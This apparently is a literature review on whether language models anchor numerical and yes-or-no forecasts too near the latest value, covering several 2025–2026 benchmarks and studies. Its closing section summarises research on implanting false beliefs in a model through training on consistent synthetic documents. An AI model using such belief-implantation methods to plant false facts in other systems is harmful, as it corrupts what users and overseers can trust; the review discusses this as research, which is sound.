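In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of whether models stay too close to the last value. They gave six models forecasting tasks that Afrouzi and colleagues had designed for people. Each value in these artificial series equals the previous value multiplied by a fixed number ρ, called the persistence, plus a random shock. When ρ is 0, the latest value contains no information about the next one, and when ρ is 1, the series is a random walk and the latest value is the best forecast.

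Bini and colleagues generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1. A model saw a chart of the first 40 values and forecast the next two. It then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in total. The perceived persistence, ρ̂, is the persistence that the model's forecasts imply. For a forecast s steps ahead, Bini and colleagues estimated it from

forecast = c + ρ̂^s × latest value,

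where c is a constant. For example, if ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for the next value is 20. If a model's forecasts average 35 in such cases, ρ̂ is 0.7, so they are too close to the latest value.

The three smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, overestimated persistence, as people do, and most strongly when the true persistence was low. The perceived persistence of the larger models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, was close to the truth one step ahead, but their forecasts five steps ahead also stayed too close to the latest value.

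None of the series had an exponential trend, which limits how far the results apply to AI quantities. When ρ is below 1, the best forecast lies between the latest value and the long-run average, but for a growing quantity it lies above the latest value. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth has a persistence of 1, and the constant c gives the expected growth. Bini and colleagues set the true constant to zero in every series, so they never tested whether models add enough growth. The models they tested are also several generations old.

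### Small models and news

A forecaster can also stay too close to an old value by reacting too little to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this with a benchmark called EvolveCast. They matched yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news items to get 1,613 pairs. A model made two forecasts for each question, one without the news and one with it. They then compared the change between the model's two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

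The models often changed their forecasts by too little. The best of them moved in the same direction as the crowd (up, down or not at all) 35% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from random guessing. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time. Giving it all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, lowered agreement to 44%.

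Part of the weak response may come from the method. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show small changes, and the chosen headline may not be what changed the crowd's forecast. The models were also all small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

### Late dates for scientific advances

Larger models have tended to expect scientific advances too late. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when specific advances would become public. For advances after each model's cutoff, the median answer was 6.5 months late for GPT-5.4, 13 months late for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26 months late for GPT-4o.

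The choice of questions exaggerates this lateness. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, so the set leaves out those that took longer than expected. Even a forecaster whose dates were right on average across all possible advances would look late on the ones that had already happened.

Wu and colleagues also varied what the models could look up. Their score for dates is 1 for the correct month and falls by about a tenth with each month of error. When dating advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 with search limited to older information, and 0.75 with unrestricted search. But an unrestricted search can find the announcement itself, so the jump to 0.75 doesn't show how much a recent value would improve a real forecast.

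One question did include a recent value. Wu and colleagues told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, and every model had predicted a later date. However, the score passed 83% so soon after April that almost any wrong forecast had to be too late.

The models also forecast scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Given a record of 56.8% in April 2026, they forecast between 59% and 68% for October, so none of them repeated the last value. But some of their forecasts for 2027 don't rise over time. DeepSeek R1 forecast 64% for April and 62% for October, although a record can't fall, and Llama 3.3 forecast 65% for both months. A model that calculated both numbers from one growth path wouldn't forecast a fall.

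### Yes-or-no questions and numbers

Language models do well on standard forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. At the time, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of questions generated from data series. The leading systems can combine several models and look up current information.

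Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. A Metaculus tournament avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

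Staying at the last value works well on some of these questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions that come from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price they received, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number tested. Such prices, like exchange rates, are hard to beat. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo on yes-or-no questions, because most things change slowly. The same advice would worsen a forecast of a quantity that is doubling rapidly.

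A good record on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that a model can forecast numbers. A model that gives a 99% chance that the record time horizon will be higher in a year will almost certainly score well, whether it expects a horizon of six hours or sixty. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far AI's success extends to less traditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 about quantiles, the points that divide a range of possible outcomes by probability.

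The Metaculus bots did slightly better than the professionals on numeric questions in spring 2026, but there were only 27 such questions. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 numeric questions about business, politics, sport and other subjects, requesting ranges that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The ranges from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained it 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst model 61.5%. Most models exceeded 80% when the outcome was between 1 and 10, but fell below 65% when it was above 100,000.

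These results show that the models' ranges were too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko don't report whether the outcomes fell above or below the ranges, so the results don't show that the forecasts were too low. A large number also isn't necessarily growing fast. The models could search news articles only up to August 2025, and the questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, so even with search they had to forecast up to five months ahead.

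### Telling a model that AI progress is fast

A search found no experiments on how a model's general belief about AI progress affects its numerical forecasts, so there is no basis for claiming that the belief makes them better or worse. An experiment could test this by comparing the effects of telling a model that progress is fast, giving it recent values, and doing both, either in the prompt or through further training.

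The closest studies tested other kinds of information. Qin and Andriushchenko found that background text generally improved the models' ranges, but the text in their published examples explains the topic without giving recent values. Yuan and colleagues put the human crowd's forecast in the prompt and saw no measurable improvement, so small models may fail to use even a helpful number.

Correct general information can also make forecasts worse. When Bini and colleagues told the larger models what kind of equation had produced a series, the models' one-step forecasts moved too close to the latest value, although they had been nearly right without this information. Telling models to think like a rational investor made their answers to questions about beliefs only about 3 percentage points more rational, which could be chance. Neither test used a growing series, so both are weak evidence about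 how a statement on AI progress would affect forecasts.

Further training might change a model's beliefs more firmly than a prompt would. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes how to implant a false fact by training a model on artificial documents that treat it as true. This works best when the documents are consistent and clearly reinforce the claim, and their realism matters much less. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that when a user argued against a belief, models abandoned it more easily if it came from a prompt than if it came from training, even when they had been trained to take facts from prompts.

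But a firmly held belief may not improve a model's forecasts. A model could maintain under pressure that AI progress is fast and still start its forecast from a value nine months old. Documents about fast progress also tend to contain recent figures, so if training on these documents improved a model's forecasts, the figures alone might be the reason.
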